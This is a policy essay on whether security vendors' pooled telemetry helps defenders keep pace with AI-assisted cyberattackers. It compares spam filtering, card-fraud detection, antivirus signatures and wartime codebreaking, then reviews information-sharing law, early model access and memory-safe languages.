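The *International AI Safety Report* of 2026 notes that a rise in detected attacks is ambiguous, because attackers may be more active or defenders may have become better at detecting attacks. Companies often present such a rise as a sign that their defences work. Suppose defenders detect 50 of 100 intrusions one year and 90 of 200 the next. Detections rise by 80%, but the share detected falls from 50% to 45%, and the number missed rises from 50 to 110. In practice nobody knows the number missed, so the published rise in detections would look like a success.

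Dwell time has a similar problem, because it includes only intruders whom somebody eventually discovers. If a company starts monitoring its routers and finds three spies who have been there for a year, its median dwell time goes up even though it is now safer. A company that never finds its spies can report a low median. SecurityWeek points out that dwell time is also not consistently related to the harm a breach causes. A ransomware gang can shut down a hospital within three days, while a spy who stays for four months may find nothing of interest.

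Measuring financial losses would be closer to what companies care about, but losses also depend on how many attackers there are and which companies they target, so a company could improve its defences and still lose more money than it did the year before.

Experiments would avoid much of this difficulty. A company could hire testers to stage the same set of intrusions twice, once with a data source switched on and once without it, and count how many its SOC stopped before any files left. The testers would have to vary the order, since the SOC would learn from the first round. A vendor releasing a detector trained on pooled telemetry could run a larger experiment by giving it to a random half of its customers first and comparing how many intrusions in each half ended in theft or extortion. Serious intrusions are rare at any one customer, so this would take thousands of customers and probably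 several months, but the largest vendors have enough customers.

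## What happened to earlier data advantages?

Experiments of that kind would take months, but some contests between attackers and better-informed defenders have already run for decades. Email providers, card companies, antivirus vendors and wartime codebreakers all had records that their opponents could not see. A little theory from international relations helps explain why some kept their lead and others lost it.

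### Technology, skill and money

Lohn credits the political scientist Robert Jervis with starting the theory of the offense-defense balance in 1978. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) attributes two questions to Jervis, namely how much a given investment in defence achieves against the same investment in attack, and how much a country gains by striking first. When attack is easier, countries have more reason to fear their neighbours and to strike before they do. Only the question about investment carries over well to computer crime, since a ransomware gang has no reason to fear an attack from a hospital.

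The answer depends on management as well as technology. In *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, Slayton (2017) compares what each side gains from an operation with what it spends, and argues that the spending depends heavily on how well an organisation manages complicated systems. Slayton blames most failures of cyber defence on poor management. One company could therefore have the advantage over an attacker while another with identical telemetry is at a disadvantage.

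Slayton's main example is Stuxnet, the malware with which the United States and Israel sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment. It probably cost the attackers more than it cost Iran, and it delayed the nuclear programme by less than three months. The operation may still have seemed worthwhile to the attackers, because both sides valued the programme so highly. The main expense was intelligence, since the attackers needed to know how Iranian engineers controlled the pressure in their centrifuges. Engineers tend to pass on such knowledge by word of mouth, so a defender's most useful private information may never appear in a log.

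### Gaps in a wall

A border wall illustrates Garfinkel and Dafoe's finding that more investment by both sides helps attackers at first and defenders later. Suppose a country has a 100-kilometre border and can afford 50 kilometres of wall. An invader can go around it. Another 50 kilometres would close the gap, so the second half is worth far more than the first. France's Maginot Line left such a gap along the Belgian border, partly because of cost, which was a significant reason, and the German army came through Belgium in 1940.

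The same thing can happen with software. Suppose a program has ten unknown flaws, and the attacker and the defender each find some of them at random. The defender repairs every flaw they find, so the attacker can use only those the defender missed. If the attacker finds A flaws and the defender finds D, the attacker will have, on average, A × (10 − D)/10 usable flaws.

| Flaws each side finds | Usable flaws the attacker can expect |
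|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 2.1 |
| 9 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 0 |

When the attacker and defender each find up to five flaws, the attacker gains more from searching harder than they lose to the defender's repairs. Beyond five, the defender has already repaired most of the flaws the attacker finds.

In the model, nobody adds new flaws. If developers add them faster than the defender finds them, the defender may never reach the lower half of the table. The two sides also search independently in the model. Garfinkel and Dafoe show that the defender does better if both sides tend to find the same flaws, and they think automated tools might have this effect.

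In missile defence, by contrast, more investment by both sides never starts to help the defender, because there is no finite set of gaps to close. Suppose an attacker fires 100 missiles at a ship, the ship fires two interceptors at each, and each interceptor has an 80% chance of hitting. A missile survives both with a probability of 0.2², or 4%, so about four get through. If the attacker doubles its missiles and the ship doubles its interceptors, about eight get through.

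Detecting intruders can give less lasting protection than repairing software, because an attacker can always try again and each attempt has some chance of going unnoticed. If AI lets attackers make ten times as many attempts, and lets defenders check ten times as many alerts equally well, ten times as many intrusions will go unnoticed.

A detection rule learned from one attack can stop every later attack that resembles it, unlike an interceptor, which works only once. Pooled data is therefore valuable to the extent that attacks repeat. Useful questions for comparing the historical cases are whether new data kept coming in, whether attackers could test against the defence, what consequences each side's mistakes had, and whether attackers went elsewhere.

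### Spam

Email providers have trained filters on their users' mail since the early 2000s, and Google says that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. More than a billion people read new messages, and some press a button to report spam, so the provider keeps getting fresh labels without paying analysts. Spammers have tried to abuse that button but have not defeated the filter.

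Spammers can also test against the filter, since anyone can open a free account and send messages to it. The defence still works because spammers need volume. In 2008, researchers infiltrated the Storm botnet, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam, and found that nearly 350 million advertising emails produced 28 sales, or one for every 12 million messages. A spammer who finds wording that passes the filter can use it only until enough recipients complain. That happens long before 12 million people have received it, so missing the first thousand messages does little harm.

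A spam filter's mistakes also do little harm. A missed advertisement wastes a few seconds of the reader's time, and a wrongly flagged message usually goes to a folder where the recipient can find it.

Private data was only part of the reason for Gmail's success against spam. Google also began requiring senders to authenticate their messages, which can be done without a record of past spam, and reported in 2023 that Gmail users were receiving 75% fewer unauthenticated messages. Better text processing, such as RETVec, also helped.

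Some criminals found ways to make money without sending email in bulk. In business email compromise, a criminal poses as a manager or supplier and asks an employee to send a payment. In 2023, victims reported to the FBI that they had lost about $2.9 billion this way. A filter that relies on data pooled from many users has little to compare with an email written for one accountant, and no other recipient can report it. The filters' success against bulk spam is therefore weak evidence of how they would handle a million emails that an AI system had written individually.

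### Payment cards

The closest parallel to a security vendor's pooled telemetry is the data that financial institutions pool to detect card fraud. In 1992, the American company FICO launched Falcon, which uses AI to detect fraudulent card payments. Falcon now covers more than four billion cards, and over 10,000 financial institutions contribute data to it. FICO's *The Fraud Consortium* says that Falcon scores a payment in 40 to 60 milliseconds, and argues that nothing predicts card fraud as well as a large number of other card transactions. Customers help label the data by reporting payments they did not make.

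A thief can test a stolen card by trying to buy something, but a suspicious purchase may prompt the bank to block the card. An attacker who tests malware against an antivirus product on an offline computer takes no such risk. A missed fraud usually costs a limited sum. A wrongly declined payment annoys a customer, who can often confirm the purchase or use another card.

FICO's *Infographic* reports that losses on US credit cards fell 71%, from 18 cents per $100 spent in 1992 to 5.2 cents in 2012. At UBS Card Center, which has used the fraud-detection software Falcon since 1999, losses fell to a tenth of their earlier level. FICO sells Falcon, and banks adopted other protections in those years, but the US decline is large enough to take seriously.

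Debit cards have a less encouraging record. ICBA's *Fed report* (2025), a summary by a trade group for small banks, says that US debit card fraud rose from 7.8 cents per $100 in 2011 to 17.6 cents in 2023. The pool of data kept growing during those years. These figures leave out payments that banks blocked, so fraud might have risen much further without that data. In Britain, according to the trade body UK Finance (2026), banks prevented £1.68 billion of unauthorised fraud in 2025 and criminals stole £703 million, so banks stopped about 70% of the attempted fraud by value.

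### Where the card thieves went

Criminologists call it displacement when a protective measure causes a crime to move to another place, target or method, and adaptation when offenders find a way to commit the same crime despite the measure. *Bridging Information Security and Environmental Criminology Research to Better Mitigate Cybercrime* (2019) describes moving elsewhere as effectively "free" for cybercriminals, who do not have to relocate physically.

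The best-known example followed the US card industry's switch in 2015 to chip cards, which are much harder to copy than cards with only a magnetic stripe. *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016* (Gerdes, Greene and Liu, 2018) uses surveys of card networks to measure fraud before and after shops began accepting chips widely.

| Measure | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| In-person payments made with a chip, by value | 3.2% | 26.4% |
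| In-person fraud | $3.68 billion | $2.91 billion |
| Remote fraud (mostly online and by phone) | $3.40 billion | $4.57 billion |
| All card fraud per $100 spent | 13.6 cents | 13.5 cents |

In-person fraud fell by $770 million, remote fraud rose by $1.17 billion, and the overall fraud rate barely changed. Thieves moving online because of the chips cannot explain all of the rise in remote fraud, since it was larger than the fall in in-person fraud. People were also shopping online more, which would have attracted thieves anyway, so the nearly flat overall rate does not show that the chips achieved nothing.

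Later figures fit the same pattern. According to the Federal Reserve, remote payments accounted for 54.3% of US debit card fraud in 2023. They also made up 34.4% of all debit card payments, up from 9.6% in 2009, and averaged $63.96, compared with $36.99 for in-person payments. Remote payments therefore made up a little under half of debit card spending by value. The fraud figures cover fewer banks than the spending figures, but fraud seems to have largely followed spending as it shifted to remote payments.

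Britain had a similar experience earlier, after it finished introducing chip cards in 2005. *Chip and Skim* (2012) reports that criminals moved to internet, mail-order and phone payments. Counterfeit card fraud, which the chips were supposed to prevent, also rose soon afterwards. A protective technology can evidently take years to work while older, weaker methods remain in use.

The US still has far more in-person fraud than other countries with chip cards. The Kansas City Fed put the 2023 rate at 14.2 cents per $100 for debit cards on networks such as Visa and Mastercard, compared with 1.0 cent for cards in Australia and 0.7 in the European Economic Area. A shortage of data probably doesn't explain the difference, since American banks have been pooling theirs since the 1990s. Personal identification numbers (PINs) may matter more. Gerdes and colleagues found that in 2015, the US fraud rate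 was 4.0 cents per $100 for in-person payments and cash withdrawals with a PIN, and 12.8 cents for in-person payments without one. PINs may not explain that whole gap, because people may use them for safer kinds of payment, but they are cheap and require no knowledge of criminals.

*Estimating the Social Cost of Corporate Data Breaches* (2026) found in survey data that victims' own losses from the misuse of existing cards and bank accounts fell around the time of the switch to chips. It attributes the drop mainly to chips, which made it clearer who was liable, and to faster detection by banks. But losses also fell for kinds of identity theft unrelated to chips, and the survey changed in 2016, so some of the drop may not be real.

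More recently, criminals have begun to persuade customers to send the money themselves. In Britain, UK Finance reports that losses from these authorised payment scams grew by 19% in 2025, to about £576 million, while losses from unauthorised fraud fell by 5%. The increase in scam losses was roughly £92 million, compared with a fall of roughly £37 million in unauthorised fraud.

Europe has seen a similar change. Its rules require many customers to prove their identity in two ways. The European Banking Authority's *Joint EBA-ECB report on payment fraud* (2025) found that this check remains effective against the fraud it was designed to stop, but that manipulation of payers is rising. Total fraud grew from €3.5 billion in 2023 to €4.2 billion in 2024 but stayed at about 0.002% of the value of all payments.

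When a scammer persuades a customer to make a payment, the bank's records show the right person, the right password and usually the right phone. A security operations center has a similar problem when an attacker logs in with a stolen password. More records of the same kind would not help either defender very much. The bank might learn more from the customer by asking who told them to send the money.

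The organisation that holds the data also may not bear the losses from mistakes. On smaller US debit networks such as Star and NYCE, merchants' losses from remote fraud rose from 5.4 cents per $100 in 2021 to 12.8 cents in 2023, while losses for the banks that issued the cards rose by only 2.5 cents. Those banks have less reason to improve a detector when merchants bear most of the losses. Similarly, a security vendor usually loses far less from a missed intrusion than its customer does.

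### Antivirus signatures

Antivirus vendors also had private collections of malicious files that customers and other contacts sent them. Their analysts wrote a signature for each new file, and the vendors distributed these signatures to all their customers. This worked well as long as viruses spread unchanged for months.

By 1990, virus writers had produced programs that changed their appearance with every copy, and criminals later automated the production of variants. In 2008, Symantec created roughly 1.7 million malware signatures, more than in all its earlier years combined. In 2014, a senior Symantec executive told the *Wall Street Journal* that antivirus was "dead" and caught only about 45% of attacks. Symantec was promoting other security services at the time, which gave the executive a reason to be blunt about antivirus.

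Vendors received new samples faster than ever, but each signature described a file that the attacker might already have stopped using. Kaya and colleagues' recordings showed the same rapid turnover of files in 2018. A vendor with ten times as many samples would have had more signatures, but they would have gone out of date just as quickly.

Attackers could test altered files on an offline copy of the product, so they adapted, in the criminologists' terms, and had no need to look for other targets. Vendors had to avoid writing overly broad signatures because false alarms could be very expensive. In April 2010, a McAfee update wrongly flagged a Windows system file as a virus and disabled computers at companies and hospitals.

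Antivirus vendors stayed in business, though, and added tools that monitor what a program does as well as what it looks like. Recording behavior won back some of their advantage, because attackers found it harder to change than a file's appearance. Much of today's EDR software descends from those tools. Signatures are still useful against attackers who reuse old files or don't know which patterns a product looks for.

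### Codes and radar

Some defenders in the Second World War hid their information much better. From 1941, British codebreakers could read many of the radio messages between German headquarters and the submarines attacking Allied convoys in the Atlantic. The navy used these messages to steer convoys around waiting submarines. New messages arrived every day and kept the data current.

Germany had no way to test whether Britain was reading its Enigma cipher, and its own investigations repeatedly concluded that the cipher was secure. To preserve this belief, Britain sometimes sent an aircraft to "discover" ships that it knew about only from decoded messages before attacking them. A security vendor cannot hide its knowledge this way, because its product reveals something about what it can detect every time it blocks a file.

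On 1 February 1942, the German navy added a fourth rotor to its submarines' Enigma machines. Allied codebreakers lost access to most of the submarines' messages overnight. They did not regain it until December, with the help of documents that British sailors had recovered from a sinking submarine, and the Allies then used it for most of the rest of the war. The codebreakers' advantage could vanish so suddenly because it depended on a single method, whereas a detector usually loses accuracy gradually as attackers change their habits.

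The submarines also changed their targets. In early 1942, many moved to the American coast, where ships still sailed without escorts, and moved on when the United States organised convoys there. The Allies' advantage in information was also less one-sided than it looked to them. Until June 1943, German codebreakers were reading the cipher the Allies used to direct their convoys.

Radar gave Germany a similar advantage over British bombers at night. On 24 July 1943, bombers attacking Hamburg dropped strips of metal foil that filled German radar screens with false echoes. Britain lost 12 of 791 aircraft, or 1.5%, compared with about 6% in earlier raids on the city. Britain had held the foil back for more than a year, partly for fear that Germany would copy it. German defenders then changed their tactics and introduced radar that the foil did not affect. When Britain attacked Nuremberg in March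 1944, it lost 95 of 795 aircraft, or about 12%.

Sometimes the attacker has the better information. Garfinkel and Dafoe describe how the Allies misled Germany about where they would land in France in 1944, which forced Germany to spread its forces among several plausible sites. Germany had to keep all of those sites ready at all times, while the Allies only had to keep their secret until the landing. An intruder who finds a flaw in a company's firewall that the company doesn't know about has a similar advantage.

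### What this suggests about telemetry

| Defender's data | Did new data stay useful? | Could attackers test cheaply? | What could one miss cost? | Where did attackers go? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk spam | Yes | Yes, but they needed volume | A few seconds | Targeted email fraud |
| Card payments | Yes | Only by risking the card | Usually a limited sum | Online payments and scams |
| Antivirus signatures | Only briefly | Yes | An infected network | The same targets, with new files |
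| Decoded submarine messages | Until the cipher changed | No | Ships and their crews | Ships without escorts |
| A vendor's pooled telemetry | Yes, where attacks repeat | Often | All of a company's data | Devices without EDR, stolen passwords |
| A company's own records | Yes, if it keeps them current | Not from outside | All of a company's data | Possibly its suppliers |

Like card data, a vendor's pooled telemetry is large and constantly renewed, but attackers can test against the vendor's product about as easily as they could against antivirus signatures. The most worrying difference from spam is the harm a miss can do. A spam filter that lets through one message in 1,000 is excellent, but if a SOC misses one intrusion in 1,000, the company may still lose all its data.

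Card fraud is probably the best guide to what vendors can expect. Their data should keep stopping attacks that resemble earlier ones for as long as customers and analysts supply labels. But total losses may still rise as attackers turn to routers, stolen passwords and employees they can deceive. A vendor could then truthfully report that its detector was improving while its customers lost more money every year.

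A company's own records are more like the decoded messages, because outsiders cannot easily test against them. But if an intruder quietly learned the company's routines, the advantage could disappear suddenly, and the company might not notice for months. Companies that rely on such records would therefore benefit from occasionally having testers imitate a well-informed intruder.

### How AI attackers differ

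In all of these cases, people did most of the attackers' work. Murphy and Stone argue that the shortage of skilled attackers has limited cyberattacks far more than any shortage of vulnerable targets. Because of this shortage, displacement helps some defenders while harming others. When a gang gives up on a well-defended bank and spends the month attacking a retailer, the bank gets some relief. A gang with enough AI agents can attack the retailer and keep attacking the bank.

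AI also makes it easier for attackers to vary what they send. Spam filters benefit from spammers having to send similar messages to millions of people, and a model that writes a new message for each recipient removes much of that benefit. Attackers can change their methods faster too. The German navy had to build new rotors and deliver them to its submarines before it could change its cipher, while an AI agent that fails with one program can write another within minutes.

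The change does not help attackers in every way. Stuxnet's developers needed information that Iranian engineers had never written down, so an AI agent could not have read it. AI attackers may also be more alike than human ones. If thousands of criminals use the same few models, their attacks may share patterns that a vendor with many customers could learn to recognise. Defenders who run those models may also find many of the same flaws before attackers do. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, this overlap favours the defender.

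Researchers could measure some of this directly, because criminals leave more traces when they move online than between streets. *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025) studied a police operation against websites that sell attacks meant to overload other people's servers. Police seized 49 of the sites' addresses in December 2022 and another 13 in May 2023, and put their own notices on them. Visits to those notices helped the researchers follow customers from one service to the next. A security vendor could similarly check whether attackers it blocks at one customer turn up at another, and how long they take to do so. If AI lets them attack both at once, the gap should shrink towards zero.

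## What follows for choosing which technologies to speed up?

Governments, foundations and companies have to decide which security work to fund before anyone has measured most of this. If vendors are right that private telemetry gives defenders a durable edge, general progress in AI may help defenders without much outside support. If they are wrong, somebody has to develop protective technology deliberately, and early enough for defenders to use it.

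### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

Differential technology development means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, or changing the order in which they arrive. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued for it in *Existential Risks* (2002) because somebody will probably develop any technology with large commercial potential, whatever others decide. An imperfect ban may be enough for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, since a little cheating does little harm, but not for a tiny machine that copies itself in the wild, where a single breach could be fatal. Bostrom thought people had more influence over how fast and in what order technologies develop than over whether they are developed. For example, he wanted vaccines and sensors to come before biological weapons.

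*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) turns the principle into an approach for governments, funders and companies. It recommends delaying technologies that increase a risk and advancing three kinds that reduce it. If the risk comes from an AI model that can write attack programs, a safety technology changes the model itself, for instance by training it to refuse such requests. A defensive technology, such as EDR, limits the harm people can do with the model. A substitute technology does the model's useful work with less risk.

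The approach requires someone who can foresee a technology's effects and change its timing. Sandbrink and colleagues concluded that both are sometimes possible, with low-emission energy as their model case. The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), uses a new name for the idea and stresses how technologies interact. In the forum post *Differential technology development preprint on the concept*, the researchers also saw merit in defining technology to include methods and the design of institutions. Under that definition, an agreement between rival vendors to share data could be as good a candidate for funding as a new detector.

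Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, introduced a related idea called defensive acceleration, or d/acc, in *My techno-optimism* (2023). In *d/acc* (2025), he adds that the shift towards defence must not depend on giving central authorities more power. He thinks free societies do best when defence is easy, and that a war of all against all or rule by the strongest is likely when it is hard.

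A vendor's telemetry pool fits Buterin's d/acc badly because it gives a few companies records from millions of machines. A company that runs a good model on its own logs comes closer to what Buterin wants. Bostrom might have liked the vendor's pool better, since he listed surveillance among the technologies worth pursuing vigorously.

Some people doubt that anyone should try to steer technology. A commenter on *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* summarised the essay's reasons: a technology's effects are hard to predict, some dangerous technologies also protect people, and those who do the steering have other motives. The commenter found them fairly weak as a case for going ahead as fast as possible. They are stronger as warnings about supporting telemetry, where the companies that would receive the support are also the main source of claims that telemetry works.

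### Why the telemetry claim matters

Suppose attackers attempt 100 intrusions a year against a group of companies, which stop 80 of them. A new generation of AI then doubles the attempts to 200. If the same AI, combined with private telemetry, lets defenders stop 95%, only ten intrusions succeed, half as many as before. If private telemetry adds little and defenders stop 85%, 30 succeed, which leaves the companies worse off than before even though they stop a larger share of attempts.

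Someone who expects the first outcome has reason to welcome faster AI progress and to oppose rules that slow defenders. Google argued in 2024 for a "balanced regulatory approach" so that attackers would not be free to innovate while defenders were held back. It objected in particular to limits on AI in critical infrastructure and to letting users opt out of AI security functions. These objections make more sense if defenders gain more than attackers from each improvement.

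*Tipping the Scales* (Withers, 2025), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), gives reasons to expect the opposite. Software can often check automatically whether an AI has found and exploited a flaw, so developers can train models on such tasks at enormous scale. By contrast, a person usually has to determine whether a 2 a.m. login belongs to an intruder. General AI progress may therefore improve the search for flaws faster than the detection of intruders. Withers also points out that general-purpose models increasingly beat models trained for one job, which should worry vendors whose advantage is specialised data.

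The third reason is cost. The strongest AI takes a lot of computing power to run, and a defender has more to cover than an attacker does. If it costs $5 to have a strong model go through one machine's daily records, a company with 10,000 machines would pay $50,000 a day. An attacker who needs the model for only 20 of those machines would pay about $100. Lohn argues that defenders can install as much computing power as they like, but this is true only if they can afford it.

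Telemetry could help with this. If a cheap detector picks out the 200 machines that most need attention, the company's bill falls to $1,000. The detector would not need to be accurate enough to raise alerts by itself, so a vendor's data might be worth more for deciding where to use an expensive model than for replacing one.

Even if telemetry gives defenders an advantage, that doesn't settle how fast AI should progress. Defenders have to connect their records to each new model, test it and decide what it may do, while an attacker can start using it the day it is released. If that work takes a year and a stronger model appears every few months, defenders could always be behind despite having better data.

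### Pooling telemetry

One way to give defenders better data is to pool what they already have, since many vendors can train on the same record without using it up. *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (Jones and Tonetti, 2020) presents an economic model of this property. In the model, companies may hoard data because they fear that competitors will use it to replace them, even though society would gain from wider use.

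Security vendors have the same reason to hoard telemetry. Suppose a vendor needs three confirmed cases of a new attack before it can write a reliable detection rule. One vendor protects half of all companies, another protects a twentieth, and attackers choose their victims at random. If the vendors work alone, each can write its rule only after three of its own customers have been attacked. If all vendors pool their data, the rule is ready after three cases in total.

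| | Customers hit before the rule, alone | Customers hit before the rule, pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Large vendor (half the market) | 3 | 1.5 |
| Small vendor (a twentieth) | 3 | 0.15 |

Both vendors' customers benefit from sharing, but the small vendor's benefit far more. The large vendor also loses a selling point. Before sharing, it could write a rule after about six attacks across the whole market, while the small vendor had to wait for about 60. The companies with the most useful data therefore have the least reason to share it.

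Members of a pool may also try to take more than they give. The Cyber Threat Alliance, through which security companies share information about attacks, deals with this by requiring every member to contribute. Governments could instead pay for contributions or buy only from vendors that contribute.

Pooling telemetry relies most on the first three of the five conditions: the data improves detection, attackers can't evade detectors without it, and they can't corrupt it. Pooling is a poor investment if attackers write a new program for each victim, because the cases would then have too little in common. It also does little for routers and other equipment that no member can monitor.

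The pool creates new risks. Telemetry shows whom employees write to and when they work, and it can reveal a merger or redundancies before the company announces them. A thief could use the records to map thousands of networks. Those maps would probably stay useful longer than the malware samples, since companies replace servers less often than criminals replace malware. If only the largest vendors can run the pool, smaller ones may leave the market, leaving more customers dependent on the same few detectors.

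Members can avoid some of these risks by sharing only their conclusions, such as a detection rule or the address an attacker used, and keeping the underlying records private. But this removes much of the context that a new model could learn from, and one member's mistake can then spread to the rest, as it did among antivirus vendors.

### The law on sharing

American companies have relied on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 when sharing information about attacks. The Act protects them from liability, including under antitrust law, when they share signs of a threat with the government or each other, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* adds that the government need not release the shared information under freedom-of-information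 law, and that companies keep their right to withhold a document in court after sharing it under the Act. Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Through September 2026* notes that the Act also authorises some security monitoring, so it is relevant to collecting telemetry as well as sharing it.

The Act's protections apply to threat indicators, such as an address that attackers used, and to defensive measures, but not to a year of ordinary logins from 1,000 companies. The Act therefore helps vendors warn each other about known attacks, but it probably does little for the pooled training data that Google proposed. Records of ordinary work may be the hardest part of a vendor's collection to replace.

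Congress originally passed the Act for ten years and has since let it lapse twice, for about six weeks in autumn 2025 and for a few days around the start of February 2026. The current extension ends on 11 December 2026. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reports that the House version of the annual defence bill would renew the Act for ten years and the Senate version would not.

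Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has blocked a long renewal. He wants it to include limits on the government's dealings with social media companies. Starks notes that new committee leadership could change this in 2027. The most senior Democrat on the committee is retiring, and the next in line, Maggie Hassan, has co-sponsored a ten-year extension. The law could lapse again before then.

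It is unclear how much the lapses have reduced sharing. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) says the lapses make it hard for companies to know whether they can rely on the Act. But Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change", though he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organisations from starting to share or from sharing more. The lapses were short and most companies probably expected Congress to end them, so his observation is weak evidence of what would happen if the protections disappeared for good.

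Daniel would also update the Act for AI, for example by naming distillation attacks, in which someone trains a model on another model's outputs to copy its abilities. He blamed staff and budget cuts for fewer alerts from CISA and less government analysis of newly published flaws. Restoring the alerts and analysis would help every defender and would not require any vendor to open its archive.

### Detailed logs as the default

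The State Department caught the 2023 theft of government email because it had paid Microsoft for a detailed log. The other 21 organisations affected also benefited. Each customer deciding whether to buy such a log considers mainly its own risk, so customers will probably buy too few. This is a reason for governments to require suppliers to include the log, even if many customers would not pay for it.

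Including a log by default relies mainly on the fourth and fifth conditions, coverage and timely action. It extends coverage to customers who would never have thought to ask for a log, but somebody still has to notice the entries. It depends less on secrecy than pooling does, because an attacker who knows the log exists may still be unable to avoid leaving an entry.

A log that nobody reads at the time still has some value, because investigators can use it later to find out what an intruder took. But the supplier has to switch logging on before the attack, as Microsoft's customers found in 2023.

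A short list of records that attackers can't avoid creating, such as records of mailbox access, new administrator accounts and changes to security settings, would be a better default than logging everything. A requirement to log everything would repeat the mistake of the US government's 2021 rules, which filled agencies' storage with data they had little use for. Suppliers know their own products and could draw up the list once for all their customers. They would also have to protect the records, since a log of who reads whose mail is sensitive.

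Privacy is a harder problem for features that are on by default than for products that customers choose. Google's objection to opt-outs is reasonable for a log that protects a whole company, because an intruder who took over an account could otherwise opt it out. The objection is less convincing when the vendor also wants to use the records to train its products. Vendors could turn on logging for the customer's own use by default and leave training on pooled records off until the customer agrees.

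### Early access to strong models

AI companies can also give defenders a strong model before releasing it to anyone else. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, called this "differential access" in *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) and proposed three levels. A developer would promote access to low-risk capabilities as widely as possible, manage access to riskier ones by checking who users are, and deny access by default to the most dangerous. Even at the strictest level, the developer would give some trusted defenders access so they could prepare before attackers obtained something similar.

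Anthropic's Project Glasswing put much of this into practice in April 2026. The first partners included Amazon, Apple, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, Microsoft and Palo Alto Networks, and Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. Starting with these companies makes sense because repairing a flaw in Windows or an Apple phone protects many people outside the project. But several of the partners already hold the largest collections of telemetry, and early access gives them another advantage over smaller competitors.

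Defenders can use a model to find and repair flaws in their own code without telemetry. This strategy depends mostly on the fifth condition, because a repair helps only if customers install it in time. If a SOC uses the model to read logs, the conditions on data quality, integrity and coverage also apply.

Mythos Preview, the model behind Glasswing, had only a short lead over other developers' models. Later in April, Britain's AI Security Institute found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed about as well on the institute's cyber tests. OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 to its customers with safeguards, so attackers could not automatically use all its capabilities. The AI-built exploit that Google reported in May also suggests that at least some attackers did not need Mythos Preview.

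Repairs took much longer. By early November, open-source maintainers had fixed at most an eighth of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. A lead of a few weeks would end well before Anthropic's usual 90-day deadline for repairs. Early access would achieve more if developers also helped defenders check and repair the flaws the model finds.

The National Academies reached a similar view about restrictions in general. It says that controlled access, export controls on AI hardware and limits on distributing models may slow the spread of the most powerful attack capabilities. But the effect is unlikely to last, because models spread through many channels, including open-weight releases in several countries. It concludes that long-term security depends more on making systems resilient, though its assessment makes no formal recommendations.

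Some of Withers's recommendations would lengthen the lead. He recommends giving the US Bureau of Industry and Security enough resources to enforce AI export controls, and he wants AI developers to protect their own systems better. A developer would lose control over access to its model as soon as someone stole a copy.

His other priorities are to strengthen ordinary cybersecurity, fund AI research that helps defence more than attack, and improve the evaluation of AI's cyber abilities, including within government. He also wants clearer US rules on what care AI developers must take and when they are liable for cyber harm, and international norms on liability for automated operations. None of his seven priorities depends on defenders' private data giving them an edge.

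### Prevention that needs no telemetry

Memory-safe code prevents a class of flaws common in older languages such as C, where a mistake can let a program read or write outside the memory set aside for a piece of data. Attackers can use this to take control. In languages such as Rust, most of these mistakes either keep the program from building or stop it when the error occurs. Microsoft and Google's Chrome team each found that about 70% of their serious flaws were memory errors.

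Google began writing more of Android's new code in memory-safe languages around 2019. That year 76% of Android's flaws were memory errors, and by 2024 only 24% were. The number of memory errors also fell, from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022. Google achieved this without rewriting all the old code, because developers gradually find and fix its errors.

This addresses a weakness in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, in which defenders eventually gain from searching harder only because the model assumes nobody adds new flaws. If developers stop adding the most common kind, defenders have a better chance of finding the rest, and AI that speeds up the search becomes more useful to them than to attackers.

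Prevention doesn't depend on any of the five conditions for the flaws it removes. If a memory-safe language rules out an error, attackers can't exploit it however well they know the detector, and nobody has to read an alert about it at night. But memory-safe languages do nothing about stolen passwords, misconfigured servers or employees who send money to a criminal. They are also slow to reach equipment such as industrial controllers, which may run for decades.

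Developers could prevent other attacks by fully fixing the cause of a flaw. Google found that more than 40% of the zero-days it discovered in 2022 were variants of previously reported flaws. A vendor needs its source code and some engineers' time to find where else it made the same mistake, but it doesn't need records from its customers' machines.

Markets tend to provide too little prevention. The National Academies compares the present with the early years of the internet, when companies could show buyers a new capability more easily than they could show that it was secure. Serious incidents eventually led to reporting rules, better development practices and cyber insurance. Funding for prevention may therefore do more than funding for detection, which vendors already have commercial reasons to develop. In 2024 DARPA, the US military's research agency, started a programme to translate old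 C code into Rust automatically, a task that few software companies would pay for on their own.

### Tools that serve both sides

Attackers can also use many protective tools. Bostrom considered an advance neutral for security if it helps attack and defence equally, unless a responsible country makes it and gains a lead. By that standard, a tool that finds flaws does little for defenders unless they get it first or can do more with the results than attackers can.

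| Protective measure | How an attacker could use it | What limits this |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled telemetry | Steal it to learn about many networks | Vendors can share rules and keep the records separate |
| Detailed logs | Read them after breaking in | The supplier can store them outside the customer's network |
| AI that finds flaws | Search for flaws to exploit | Identity checks, until other models catch up |
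| Memory-safe languages | Write more reliable malware | Malware seldom has to withstand attacks |

The BlackCat gang wrote its ransomware in Rust, but criminals gain little from the language compared with what everyone else gains from a safer phone.

AI that finds software flaws is much closer to neutral between attackers and defenders. In August 2025 DARPA finished a two-year contest for systems that find and repair flaws without human help. In the final, the systems found 86% of the planted flaws and repaired 68%. Most of the finalists then published their systems as open-source software, so any maintainer or criminal could use them.

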